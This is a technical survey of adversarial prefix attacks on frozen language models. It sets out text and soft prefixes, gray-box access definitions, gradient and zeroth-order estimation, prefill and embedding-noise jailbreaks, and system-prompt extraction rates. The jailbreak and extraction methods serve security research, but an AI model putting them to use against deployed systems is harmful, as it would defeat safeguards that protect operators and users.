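# Adversarial prefix attacks on frozen language models under black-box and gray-box access

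## Frozen models, prefixes and front modules

An adversarial prefix attack changes a language model's output by changing only its input. The attacker leaves the model's weights (the learned numbers that fix how it computes) as they are and trains something to place in front of it, which can be a stretch of text, a set of numerical vectors, or a second model that writes or alters the input. The model under attack is called the frozen target in this report. Developers use the same technique for ordinary purposes, because storing one trained prefix per task takes far less space than storing one retrained model per task.

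An attacker's success depends on what they can send to the target model and read back from it. With black-box access they can only send and receive text, while with white-box access they have all the weights. Papers use "gray-box" for several kinds of partial access in between.

### One input through the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), a tokenizer turns a short greeting into three tokens numbered 7592, 2088 and 999. An embedding table then maps each number to a vector. After that, the model handles only vectors, so an attacker who can insert vectors directly does not need real tokens.

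The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each containing causal self-attention and a small feed-forward network (*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, 2025). Self-attention moves information between positions, and "causal" means that each position draws only on itself and the positions to its left. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. After the last block, a matrix converts the final position's vector into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model selects a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation until the reply is complete.

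In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) write the model's computation as hᵢ = LM(zᵢ, h₍<ᵢ₎), where the activations hᵢ at position i depend on the token zᵢ and on the activations to its left. The weights are constants, so someone who cannot change them can still influence the activations at every later position by controlling the prefix. In a chat service, a user's prefix usually comes after the developer's hidden instructions, called the system prompt, and before the rest of the user's text.

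### How earlier positions influence later ones

Li and Liang illustrate the intuition behind prefixes with a name. A language model is much more likely to produce "Obama" if the preceding word is "Barack". Earlier words influence later ones through attention. At each position, an attention layer computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The output at a position is a weighted average of the values at that position and all earlier ones. Each value's weight is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), which measures how well the current position's query matches that value's key, where d is the dimension of the key vectors.

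A prefix adds its own keys and values to that average. By the algebra in Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, the result is a mixture:

output with prefix = (1 − α) × output without prefix + α × weighted average of the prefix's values

Here α is the prefix's share of the total weight across prefix and input. If ten prefix positions precede ninety input tokens and all match the query equally well, α is 0.1. If training raises the prefix's scores by 2 before the exponential, each prefix position counts about 7.4 times as much and α rises to roughly 0.45. The same trained prefix would have a share of only 0.07 in front of 990 input tokens. Wang and colleagues regard this dilution as a main reason trained prefixes do poorly on modern models with long inputs.

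Within a single layer, a prefix can shrink the original output and add something to it, but it cannot change how much the input tokens matter relative to one another. This limit is weaker in deeper models, because the altered output of one layer is used to compute the queries and keys of the next. Wang and colleagues measured substantial changes in the attention patterns of deep models, although earlier work on shallow models had suggested otherwise.

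In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied queries that extract a hidden system prompt. Across 200,000 test cases on each of three open models, successful queries tended to draw the model's attention away from the developer's defensive instructions, beginning with the first token of the reply. Attention scores for the query tokens and the instruction tokens differed only modestly before softmax, which then magnified the gap.

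Those queries, however, came after the instructions. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) examined jailbreaks placed before a request and found that most layers attended mainly to the request even when the attack worked, though the prefix got more attention in the early layers. The prefix may act early by changing how the request's activations form, so that later layers attend to an already altered request, but the measurement is only consistent with this explanation and doesn't prove it.

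### What can stand in front

A **text prefix** is a sequence of ordinary tokens placed before the rest of the input. It can be added through any channel that accepts text. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes a simple case in which one short prefix p, built in advance for a given target, is prepended to every request x (x → p‖x). The prefix makes replies longer and therefore more expensive.

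A **soft prefix** is a sequence of trained vectors placed before the input's token embeddings. With L positions and embeddings of length d, it is an L × d matrix of trainable values, and its rows need not match the embedding of any word. Training this matrix is called prompt tuning. Someone who can only send text to the model cannot submit a soft prefix, because it must be inserted at the embedding layer.

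To insert a **prefix at every layer**, Li and Liang store trained activations for the prefix positions, so the model never computes those activations itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes an equivalent method that learns the prefix's attention keys and values directly. Li and Liang rank the three kinds of prefix from least to most expressive as text, embeddings and all layers, and the access an attacker needs increases in the same order. "Prefix tuning" properly means the version at every layer, but *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses "harmful prefix tuning" for an attack it describes as learned embeddings before the input.

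All of these are fixed once training ends. A **front module** is a trained component that computes something new for each input. It comes in two forms.

One form of front module is a linear transformation inserted between the embedding layer and the layers above it. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, use one to weaken the directions that separate harmful words from harmless ones. They report success on about 89% of attempts, averaged over five open models. The attacker must be able to alter the vectors inside the pipeline but does not change the internal weights.

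In the other form, used in *PISmith* (2026) and *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacker model writes a new passage for each case, and the target receives it as ordinary text. *Climbing the Hill* specifies that the attacker can query the target but cannot obtain its weights or logits. BlackVIP, a closely related computer vision method covered in *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025), trains a small generator network to produce a visual prompt for each image fed to a large model, using only queries to that model.

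### The common objective

Most of these attacks solve versions of one problem. Write x for an input, y for the output the attacker wants, p for the prefix and φ for the frozen weights. The attacker chooses p to

minimise the average over x of −log P(y | p, x; φ).

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that product, is a sum with one term per token. If the target gives the three tokens of a wanted output probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the product is 0.045 and the loss is 3.10. A prefix that raises these probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 increases the product to 0.648 and reduces the loss to 0.43.

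Averaging over many inputs makes a prefix reusable. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) optimised short token sequences this way in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They noted that once someone has found such a trigger, anyone can use it to attack the model without access to its internals. With a front module, the fixed prefix p becomes a function of the input x, and the attacker trains that function's parameters. The model's weights φ stay constant in both cases.

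A soft prefix is the easiest to optimize, because gradients pass back through the frozen layers to the trained vectors. Tokens are discrete, so finding a text prefix requires some kind of search. An attacker who sees only replies also has no probabilities from which to compute the loss. *Climbing the Hill* therefore replaces the loss with the share of single attempts that succeed, and trains the attacker model to raise that share.

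The choice of y also matters. Simko and colleagues run two attacks through the embedding layer. In one, the target output is only an agreeable opening phrase, which they expect the model to follow with a compliant answer. In the other, it is a large set of complete harmful replies. The opening phrase is a proxy for compliance, but a model can produce it and then give a useless answer.

### From image classifiers to language models

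The idea began with image classifiers. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made six networks perform new tasks. The networks had been trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The researchers placed a small image, such as a handwritten digit, in the middle of a larger one and trained the pixels of the border, using the same border for every digit. They chose beforehand which ImageNet label would stand for each answer. In a square-counting task, for example, "ostrich" meant ten. Training used full access to the weights and minimised the negative log-probability of the assigned label, plus a penalty on the size of the trained values.

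The reprogrammed networks reached 95 to 98% test accuracy on digits, at least 97% on counting squares, and 59 to 69% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Prior training mattered a lot. With random weights, five of the six architectures reached only 10 to 45% on the digit task, although the sixth reached 93%. Adversarial training, a common defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data, made almost no difference.

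Elsayed and colleagues also explained why the method needs a nonlinear network. In a linear model, the output is the sum of a term from the picture and a term from the border, so the border can push the output towards a fixed answer but cannot change how the network processes the picture. The single attention layer described above has a similar but milder limit, and depth helps in both cases.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot adjust it smoothly like pixels. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues put a trained remapping in front of a fixed classifier. The remapping replaces each token of the new task with a token from the classifier's vocabulary, taking neighbouring tokens into account. In today's terms, it is a small front module that outputs text. With access to the classifier's weights, they trained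 the remapping with gradients, using a smoothed version of the token choice. Without the weights, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. They called this second setting black-box, but their attacker also knew the classifier's vocabulary.

Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021), in *WARP*, brought the idea to pretrained language models. They trained a few embeddings around the input of a frozen RoBERTa model, plus one output vector per class, for at most 25,000 trained numbers per task. This scored 81.6 on GLUE, a benchmark of language-understanding tasks, against 88.1 for the same model with all 355 million weights retrained. Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit the image work as their inspiration and describe Li and Liang's prefix-tuning as a similar method developed in parallel. The method's full name includes the word "adversarial",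 but its purpose was benign. Hostile and helpful uses have the same loss and differ only in the choice of y.

### Techniques that look similar

Fine-tuning minimises the same loss as a prefix attack but adjusts φ instead of p. This difference affects more than storage. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as evidence given to a fixed predictor, and argue that some target tasks can't be achieved with any prompt and require new weights.

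Other methods add vectors to a model's activations or insert small trained layers, called adapters, between the frozen ones. These methods change the activations at a position directly, while a prefix adds extra positions that influence later ones through attention. A text prefix can also be added without access to the network's internals.

In a causal model, a token's activations depend only on that token and those before it. A prefix therefore affects the request's activations but is not affected by the request, while a suffix is affected by the request but cannot change the request's activations. Eddoubi and colleagues compared the two with the same optimiser, the same objective and white-box access, on 100 harmful requests with GPT-4 as judge. The prefix had a higher success rate than the suffix on Qwen2.5-7B (60% against 45%) but a lower one on Mistral-7B (71% against 94%), and the suffix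 did better by smaller margins on three other models. When they counted a success if the trained tokens worked in either position, the success rate of the prefix-trained attack on Vicuna-7B rose from 83% to 99%, though some of that gain comes from having a second try.

Prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's own reply, is the easiest to confuse with an input prefix. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) defines a prefill attack as one in which the attacker fixes the first k tokens of the reply and the model generates from token k + 1 onwards. The attacker writes a compliant opening directly instead of using an input prefix to make one probable. This requires control over the start of the reply, which *Sockpuppetting* (2026) notes is available when the attacker runs an open-weight model or when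 a commercial interface offers prefilling. Some studies combine the two methods. Simko and colleagues let their attacker model rewrite the prompt and also choose up to 50 characters of the reply, which gives it more than text-only access.

### What attackers want, and how researchers count success

The best-known goal is the *jailbreak*, which means getting a model to produce what it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. In *prompt injection*, the attacker targets a user with an innocent task by hiding another task in material that the model processes, such as a web page. *PISmith* gives the example of an attack that puts a phishing link in the model's answer.

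An attacker may also want *false answers*. Wallace and colleagues cut a model's accuracy at recognising valid inferences from 89.94% to 0.55% by putting one word in front of a statement. *Reuse for another task" is the original goal of Elsayed and colleagues, who worried about theft of computing power and about services doing work that their owners forbid. Attackers may also want to run up bills or extract system prompts. Yang and colleagues got more than 80% of 1,200 commercial applications to reveal their hidden instructions, using only public interfaces.

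Researchers usually measure these attacks by their success rate, the share of attempts or test cases that a specified judge counts as successful. When the attack aims for a false answer, the judge can simply compare the model's answer with the planted one, and Wallace and colleagues required an exact match. Harmful text has no reference answer, so researchers mostly use another language model as the judge, and the success rate then depends on decisions unrelated to the attack.

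One such decision is how many tries to allow. Struppek and colleagues count a request as broken if any of 23 strategies works in any of five variants, which gives 115 chances. For a fair comparison, they gave plain requests the same number of chances, and DeepSeek-R1 produced at least one harmful reply for 83% of the requests with no attack. Rates from 115 tries are therefore not directly comparable with the single-attempt rate in *Climbing the Hill*.

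The choice of judge can matter even more. Simko and colleagues scored their attacker model against Llama-3 8B with several judges. Without added defences, the success rate was 98.5% under WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier, and 66.3% under a stricter judge instructed to count only usable, concrete help. Against a version with circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the internal representations behind harmful output, the rate was still 98.0% under WildGuard but fell to 12.7% under the stricter judge.

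## What black-box and gray-box access mean

A success rate also depends on the attacker's access to the target, which one-word labels describe poorly. "Gray-box" may refer to what the attacker can send, what they can read back, or what they knew beforehand. An attacker can have extensive access of one kind and very little of the others.

### Sending, reading and knowing

An attacker can use only the kinds of prefix that the interface accepts, which range from text alone to trained vectors at every layer. Some interfaces also let the caller write the start of the reply or set a logit bias, which raises or lowers the score of a chosen token.

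The attacker's options for training the prefix depend on what they can read from the model. A reply shows only whether an attempt worked, while token probabilities or a loss can show how close a failed attempt came. A gradient shows which direction to change each number in the prefix, and activations let the attacker target the model's internal state instead of its output.

Seeing probabilities rather than only replies helps an attacker greatly when success is rare. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested Google's Gemini models against instructions hidden in retrieved data such as emails. Their black-box attacker minimises the share of training cases in which the attack fails, and their gray-box attacker can minimise the average negative log-probability of success. Suppose a change to the hidden text raises the chance of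 success from 0.1% to 1%. An attacker who sees only replies and makes 100 attempts with each version has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no success with either, and so of not learning that the change helped. An attacker who can compute the probability sees the negative log-probability fall from 6.9 to 4.6.

Prior knowledge is what the attacker knows before the first query, such as the architecture, the tokenizer, or the weights of one component. It lets them do part of the work on their own computer. Shi and colleagues list it separately from control and access level. Their attacker can plant an email but can't write the user's request. The attacker may know roughly what the user will ask, but doesn't know the private data they want to steal.

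Access can also change between building an attack and using it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access while training a prefix, but may have only a chat window when using that prefix against a service that runs the same model.

| Attacker sends | Reads from the target | Knows beforehand | Can train | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Nothing while building the attack | A surrogate | A text prefix, on the surrogate | Black-box |
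| Text | Replies | Nothing | A text prefix or a front module that writes text | Black-box |
| Text | Token probabilities or a loss | Sometimes the tokenizer | A text prefix, by search on scores | Gray-box, sometimes black-box |
| Text and the start of the reply | Replies | The chat format | A text prefix and an opening for the reply | No settled label |
| Text or images | Replies | Weights of one component | An input aimed at that component | Gray-box |
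| Embeddings | Replies, perhaps probabilities | A compatible embedding table | A soft prefix, without the target's gradients | No settled label |
| Embeddings | Gradients at the embedding layer | Length of the embeddings | A soft prefix or front module, by gradient descent | Gray-box |
| Embeddings and intermediate-layer inputs | Gradients at each entry point | Length of the vectors at each entry point | A prefix at several or all layers | Gray-box |
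| Anything | Any activation or gradient | All weights | Any of these | White-box |

### One label, many meanings

In work on language models, gray-box access most often means that the attacker sees token probabilities. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) is about detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. Its gray-box attacker sees the tokenization and the logit of each token, while its black-box attacker sees only generated text. Shi and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, but they also count indirect ways of approximating the probabilities as gray-box.

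The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses white-box, gray-box and black-box to describe what the attacker knows, and treats query access as a separate capability. Attacks that read logits or confidence scores therefore count as black-box if the attacker knows nothing about the architecture or training data. Gray-box covers partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Shi and colleagues would call an attacker who reads token probabilities from an unknown model gray-box, while NIST would call the same attacker black-box. The labels are reversed for an attacker who knows the architecture but reads only the model's replies.

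Several other papers also use "gray-box" for prior knowledge, but the knowledge differs. In *CacheTrap* (2025), the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), the attacker sees only sampled replies, as in the black-box setting, but knows how the developer fine-tuned the model and on how many examples. The attacker also has similar data. In *VEAttack* (2025), the attacker has the weights of a vision encoder, the component that turns images into vectors for a language model. *Fun-tuning* (2025) instead uses the term for what the attacker can read, which is a loss reported by a provider's fine-tuning service.

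*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys 65 works on models that handle images, sound or video as well as text. It classes 36 as black-box, 16 as white-box, 4 as gray-box and 9 as mixed. Its gray-box category includes attackers who have access to a vision encoder or a captioning module, or who know the training-data distribution. The category can therefore include both attackers who can compute gradients through a component and attackers who cannot.

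Auditors and investigators define grey-box access in their own ways. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), it can include input embeddings, activations and sampling probabilities, while fine-tuning belongs to white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) builds on that scheme but counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, although a model that an evaluator fine-tunes is no longer frozen. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has server logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but no model internals. A system prompt would help someone design a text prefix by showing what text comes before it, but it provides no gradient.

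Papers can the label the same attack differently. AutoDAN improves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, which alters and recombines candidate prompts and keeps the ones that score best. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) lists it as white-box, as does *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024), which presents a later attack with a similar name. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) calls AutoDAN a typical gray-box attack because it uses the model's probability distribution.

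The gray-box label fits better if attacks are classified by the information the algorithm uses. A genetic algorithm needs a score for each candidate, which probabilities can supply, but no gradient. Experimenters usually run such attacks on models whose weights they hold, which may explain the white-box label. But *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* doesn't label every attack on an open-weight model white-box. All seven of its targets were open-weight, and it labels one of its attacks black-box and another gray-box.

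"Black-box" also covers a wide range of access, from attackers who can learn from thousands of the target's replies to those who have none to learn from. Li and colleagues define a gray-box attacker as one who can't reach the parameters but can observe the model's responses or behaviour. Taken literally, that includes anyone who reads a reply, yet they class GPTFuzzer, which queries its target many times, as black-box. Their own attack is also black-box, but it needs nothing from the target while they build the prompt, because a surrogate guides the search.

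### A model that exposes only its entry points

*Task-Specific Adaptation with Restricted Model Access* (Levy, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2025) defines gray-box access more precisely than most attack papers, though its purpose is benign. It considers a provider that wants customers to adapt a model without seeing its weights or architecture. For instance, a hospital might let outsiders adapt a medical-imaging model to a new diagnosis. The provider opens one or more entry points to the model. At each one, the customer learns the length of the vectors it accepts and the gradient of the customer's loss with respect to those vectors.

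In the setting they call DarkGray, the only entry point is the model's original input. The customer trains an adapter A in front of the frozen model F and another, B, behind it, which changes the computation from F(x) to

B(F(A(x))).

Both adapters start as the identity function, so the combined system initially behaves exactly like F. A training step then works as follows:

1. The customer computes z = A(x) and passes it to the model, which returns F(z).
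2. The customer applies B and computes a loss ℓ from the result.
3. The gradient of ℓ passes back through B and the hidden layers of F, and the customer receives ∂ℓ/∂z.
4. The chain rule converts ∂ℓ/∂z into gradients for the parameters of A, because the customer knows how z depends on them. B lies outside the model, so its gradients need no help from the provider.

For images, A consists of convolutional layers with no nonlinear step between them. For text, it consists of just two trained vectors. One, p, joins the sequence as an extra token, and the other, s, shifts every existing embedding:

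(e₁, …, eₙ) → (p, e₁ + s, …, eₙ + s).

The text adapter thus combines a soft prefix of length one with a very simple front module. Longer prefixes did not clearly help on BLIP, a model that matches images with text. One to eight extra vectors worked about equally well, and 32 or more worked slightly worse.

The LightGray setting adds entry points inside the model. Levy and colleagues put a trained vector into each of 12 transformer layers, where it changes the attention scores. Across an image encoder and a text encoder, there are at most 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 trained numbers.

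The number of parameters DarkGray trained was 0.10% of the model's own total for BLIP, 0.42% for CLIP (another image-text model), and 1.57% for DINOv2 (an image model). Levy and colleagues compared both settings with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weight matrices, sized here to match DarkGray's parameter count. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the top answer was right. "Output layer only" means a linear layer trained on the model's output, without needing gradients through the model.

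| Task and model | Original | Output layer only | DarkGray | LightGray | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding photos from captions (COCO), BLIP | 47.0 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 53.1 |
| Finding cars by make, model and year, BLIP | 64.0 | 78.1 | 97.2 | 98.5 | 90.1 | 98.1 |
| Finding videos from captions (VATEX), BLIP | 31.3 | 38.3 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 |
| Classifying sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), CLIP | 47.0 | 57.3 | 67.5 | 60.1 | 69.0 | 81.1 |
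| Finding the photo that matches a sketch, DINOv2 | 8.6 | 21.1 | 31.2 | 53.4 | 58.7 | 69.2 |

On the photo and car tasks, access to the input and its gradient was nearly as useful as access to the weights. With sketches, which look unlike the photographs DINOv2 was trained on, DarkGray reached less than half the score of full fine-tuning. LightGray's additional entry points raised that score a lot, but LightGray did worse than DarkGray at classifying sketches.

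These numbers overstate what an attacker could do by changing only the input, because DarkGray also changes the output. On COCO, the original CLIP model ranked the right result first in 31.6% of cases. Input adapters alone raised this to 37.3%, output adapters alone to 41.1%, and both together to 43.0%.

The evidence on language models is also limited. The only test on a text model used DeBERTa, a text classifier, to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. LightGray scored 79.7%, against 77.2% for LoRA, 91.2% for full fine-tuning and 68.4% for the original model. Levy and colleagues could not get input-only adaptation to work with BLIP-2, an image-captioning system that feeds image features into a frozen language model. LightGray performed about as well as LoRA on that system.

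Levy and colleagues argue that hiding the weights makes theft and misuse less likely, but they did not test security, and they leave to future research whether someone could reconstruct the model from its gradients. They also note that training more vectors per layer improved LightGray's results, but that each added vector exposes more gradients.

The entry points could let someone attack the model without copying it. Because the customer chooses the loss, an attacker could choose one that rewards a harmful output. The DarkGray interface would then supply the gradients needed to train a soft prefix, while keeping every weight secret. A provider could try to restrict the losses it accepts, but the scheme includes no such check.

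### What real interfaces accept and return

Some ordinary server software offers embedding access. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, can take embeddings in place of text. An operator has to enable this feature when starting the server. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* advises enabling it only for trusted users, because embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the engine.

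The caller's control depends on the request format. In the chat format, the caller can place embeddings anywhere within a message, and the server adds the markers that separate the system prompt, the user's turn and the reply. In the older completions format, the server adds nothing, so the caller must supply embeddings for the entire conversation, including any system prompt and the marker that opens the model's turn. The caller can also continue past that marker and supply the start of the reply.

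NVIDIA's NIM, a packaged server that can run on vLLM, has the same feature, which the operator must also turn on. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* recommends it for privacy, since an application can convert sensitive text into vectors before sending it. The client needs the model's embedding layer or a compatible one. The server returns no gradients, only generated text and a log-probability field, which is empty in NVIDIA's example.

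vLLM's default of turning prompt embeddings off has more to do with software security than with jailbreaks. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* describes a memory flaw in how some versions handled embeddings sent by users, which could crash the server and might have let an attacker run code on it. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), the first fix only turned prompt embeddings off by default, so servers that enabled them could still crash. Neither notice discusses using a soft prefix to steer the model.

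Token probabilities are easier to get. By default, vLLM returns log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position, a limit it takes from OpenAI's chat interface. The operator can change or remove this limit, or configure vLLM to return raw logits.

An attacker who can change an interface's settings can sometimes recover probabilities that it doesn't return. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to do this with OpenAI's interface, which at the time returned the log-probability of the most likely token and let callers set a logit bias. The caller raises the bias on a chosen token until the model just begins to select it. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 and the chosen token needs a bias of 3 to match it, the chosen token's probability is 0.6 × e⁻³, or about 0.03. Halving the search range with each query finds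 the bias to a precision of 0.01 within a range of 20 in about 11 queries.

An attacker needs no special signal from the model to write the start of its reply. In January 2026, *Sockpuppetting* reported that inserting an agreeable opening into the reply worked far more often than an optimised suffix on three open-weight models. On a hosted service, the provider decides whether to accept such an opening, so results that depend on it apply only to hosted services that accept one.

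### Cases that don't fit the labels

A NIM server that accepts embeddings but returns only text can be called black-box because the attacker sees only text, or gray-box because the attacker can submit embeddings. The practical risk depends on what the attacker knows. In NVIDIA's example, the client computes embeddings with a downloaded copy of Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights are public, and the server runs the same model. Such a client could train a soft prefix on the local copy with full gradients and then submit it, so withholding the server's gradients would not protect it.

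The attacker is in a much weaker position if the weights are private. NIST lists methods that estimate gradients from scores, and these could in principle work on embeddings if the server returns probabilities. But a soft prefix of 20 vectors, each 4,096 numbers long, has 81,920 values, and nudging each one up and down would take 163,840 queries for a single gradient estimate. Methods that nudge many values at once need fewer queries but give noisier estimates. If the server returns only text, most small nudges leave the reply unchanged, so the attacker can't tell from them which way to adjust the prefix.

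Access also depends on who can reach the entry point. NVIDIA describes a setup in which a proxy converts users' text into embeddings and forwards them to the server. If the operator lets outsiders send only text to the proxy, they have no embedding access, even though the server accepts embeddings. Someone who controls the proxy has embedding access to the same model.

Some auditors can run any computation on a model but can't copy its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls this "de facto white-box" access and classes it as a very light shade of gray-box access. The restriction matters a lot to a provider worried about theft, but it makes almost no difference to someone training a prefix, who needs gradients through the weights but not a copy of them.

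## Soft prefixes trained through the frozen model

Training a soft prefix is ordinary gradient descent on a small number of vectors. An attacker with white-box access can do all of it on their own computer. An attacker without the weights can still do most of it if the model's host accepts embeddings and returns gradients.

### The training loop

The attacker collects some inputs, pairs each with a wanted output, and creates k vectors of the same length as the model's token embeddings. The vectors can start as random numbers or as copies of real tokens' embeddings. Training then repeats five steps:

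1. Put the k vectors in front of an input's embeddings, and put the wanted output after the input.
2. Run the frozen model forward and read the probability it gives to each token of the wanted output.
3. Add up the negative logarithms of those probabilities to get the loss.
4. Send the gradient of the loss back through the frozen layers to the k vectors.
5. Move the vectors a small step against the gradient, and leave the weights as they are.

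The target output is already in the input, so one forward pass gives the probability of every target token without generating any text.

Steps 2 and 4 need the weights. The backward pass uses them at every layer because they determine how a change in the layer's input affects its output. With an interface like the one Levy and colleagues describe, the provider runs both steps and the attacker does the rest, although the attacker would also need the embedding table to copy real tokens' embeddings.

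Step 5 may need even less than the full gradient. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) compared several update rules in *Soft Prompt Threats* and found signed gradient descent the most stable. It changes every number in the vectors by the same amount, using only the sign of the gradient to decide whether each number goes up or down. An attacker could therefore run this method even if the provider returned only the signs.

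### A worked example

Take a model that averages one prefix vector p with one input vector x and scores the wanted output as

s = w · (p + x) / 2.

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score s into a probability. Let the frozen weights be w = (1, −1), the input x = (0, 1) and the starting prefix p = (0, 0). The average of p and x is (0, 0.5), so the score is −0.5, the probability is about 0.38 and the loss is about 0.97.

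The gradient of the loss with respect to p is (probability − 1) × w/2, which is −0.62 × (0.5, −0.5), or about (−0.31, 0.31). A step of size 2 against the gradient moves the prefix to (0.62, −0.62) and leaves w and x unchanged. The score rises to 0.12 and the probability to about 0.53, while the loss falls to 0.63.

Someone who knows w can compute that gradient, but they can take the same step without knowing w if the provider sends them (−0.31, 0.31). In a model this simple, the gradient also reveals the direction of w, which is a small example of the reconstruction risk that Levy and colleagues left open.

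### Estimating the gradient from losses

If the provider returns only the loss, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one number of p at a time. Raising the first number from 0 to 0.01 lowers the loss from 0.9741 to 0.9710, a slope of about −0.31. Raising the second number instead increases the loss to 0.9772, a slope of about 0.31. Computing the three losses takes three forward passes and gives the gradient almost exactly.

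This method, called finite differences, needs one pass for each number in the prefix plus one for the starting point. The earlier example of 20 vectors has 81,920 numbers, so each gradient takes about 82,000 passes, half as many as nudging every number both up and down would take. 200 training steps would take more than 16 million passes.

Better zeroth-order estimators (methods that use loss values but no gradients) change all the numbers at once. A standard one draws a direction u in which every entry is randomly +1 or −1, measures the loss L on both sides of the current prefix, and estimates the gradient as

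ĝ = u × [L(p + εu) − L(p − εu)] / 2ε,

where ε is a small number. This takes two passes however long the prefix is. In the toy model, half of the possible directions give exactly twice the true gradient. The other half give zero, because raising or lowering both numbers together leaves the score unchanged. The average is right, but no single estimate is.

The noise grows with the length of the prefix. For a prefix of 81,920 numbers, the squared length of one estimate is on average 81,920 times that of the true gradient, so nearly all of the estimate is noise. Averaging over many directions reduces the error slowly, and it takes about 82,000 directions, or 164,000 passes, just to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient itself. Finite differences need fewer passes to produce an accurate gradient.

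The attacker can save passes by taking a small, noisy step after every two passes instead of waiting for an accurate gradient. The errors partly cancel over many steps. The size of the saving depends on the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves equally in all 81,920 directions, a noisy step makes on average only about 1/82,000 of the progress of a true gradient step, and the saving disappears. If it curves appreciably in only 100 directions, a noisy step makes about 1/100 of that progress, so about 200 passes achieve as much as one true gradient step. A shorter prefix also reduces the number of passes, since finite differences on a single vector take only 4,097.

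All of these methods need a loss. An attacker who can submit embeddings but sees only replies can't measure how the loss changes, but may not need to. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the embeddings of a harmful request, read the reply, and tried again with fresh noise until a reply was harmful. This worked for all 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, on each of six open models.

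Without noise, 20 attempts per request produced harmful replies to 97% of the requests on one of those models and 99% on another, but only 8% on Llama-3.1-8B, so the noise made a large difference there. Dubey and colleagues chose the noise level separately for each model and made more than 20 attempts on requests where the attack kept failing, so the perfect score partly reflects the extra attempts.

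Random noise produces no reusable prefix, because the attacker has to start again with each request. But because the attack works, hiding gradients and probabilities is weak protection for a server that accepts embeddings. A server like vLLM takes whole embeddings, so the attacker would still need the embedding table to build the request before adding noise.

### The 2024 attacks

Two papers from 2024 showed that an attacker can do a lot by training a few vectors. Both placed the vectors after the request, so they trained soft suffixes rather than prefixes. The training loop is the same, but success rates may differ.

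In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) used white-box access to train a single vector on ten examples for each goal. The table shows how many of 100 test cases succeeded. For comparison, it includes GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a white-box method that uses gradients to search for a sequence of ordinary tokens.

| Goal | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
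|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, one trained vector | 96 | 95 | 60 | 82 |
| Jailbreak, GCG tokens | 51 | 48 | 21 | 30 |
| Answer in the style of a pirate | 98 | 99 | 98 | 84 |
| Repeat the system prompt exactly | 100 | 96 | 98 | 98 |

A jailbreak counted as successful if the model did not refuse and gave a reasonable answer. With five vectors instead of one, the success rate on Llama 2 rose from 60% to 88%. The system prompts in the table were short instructions. On longer, real prompts, the text that Vicuna-7B produced overlapped less with the original. It scored 0.68 out of 1 on a standard similarity measure, or 0.82 when the vector was trained on 100 examples.

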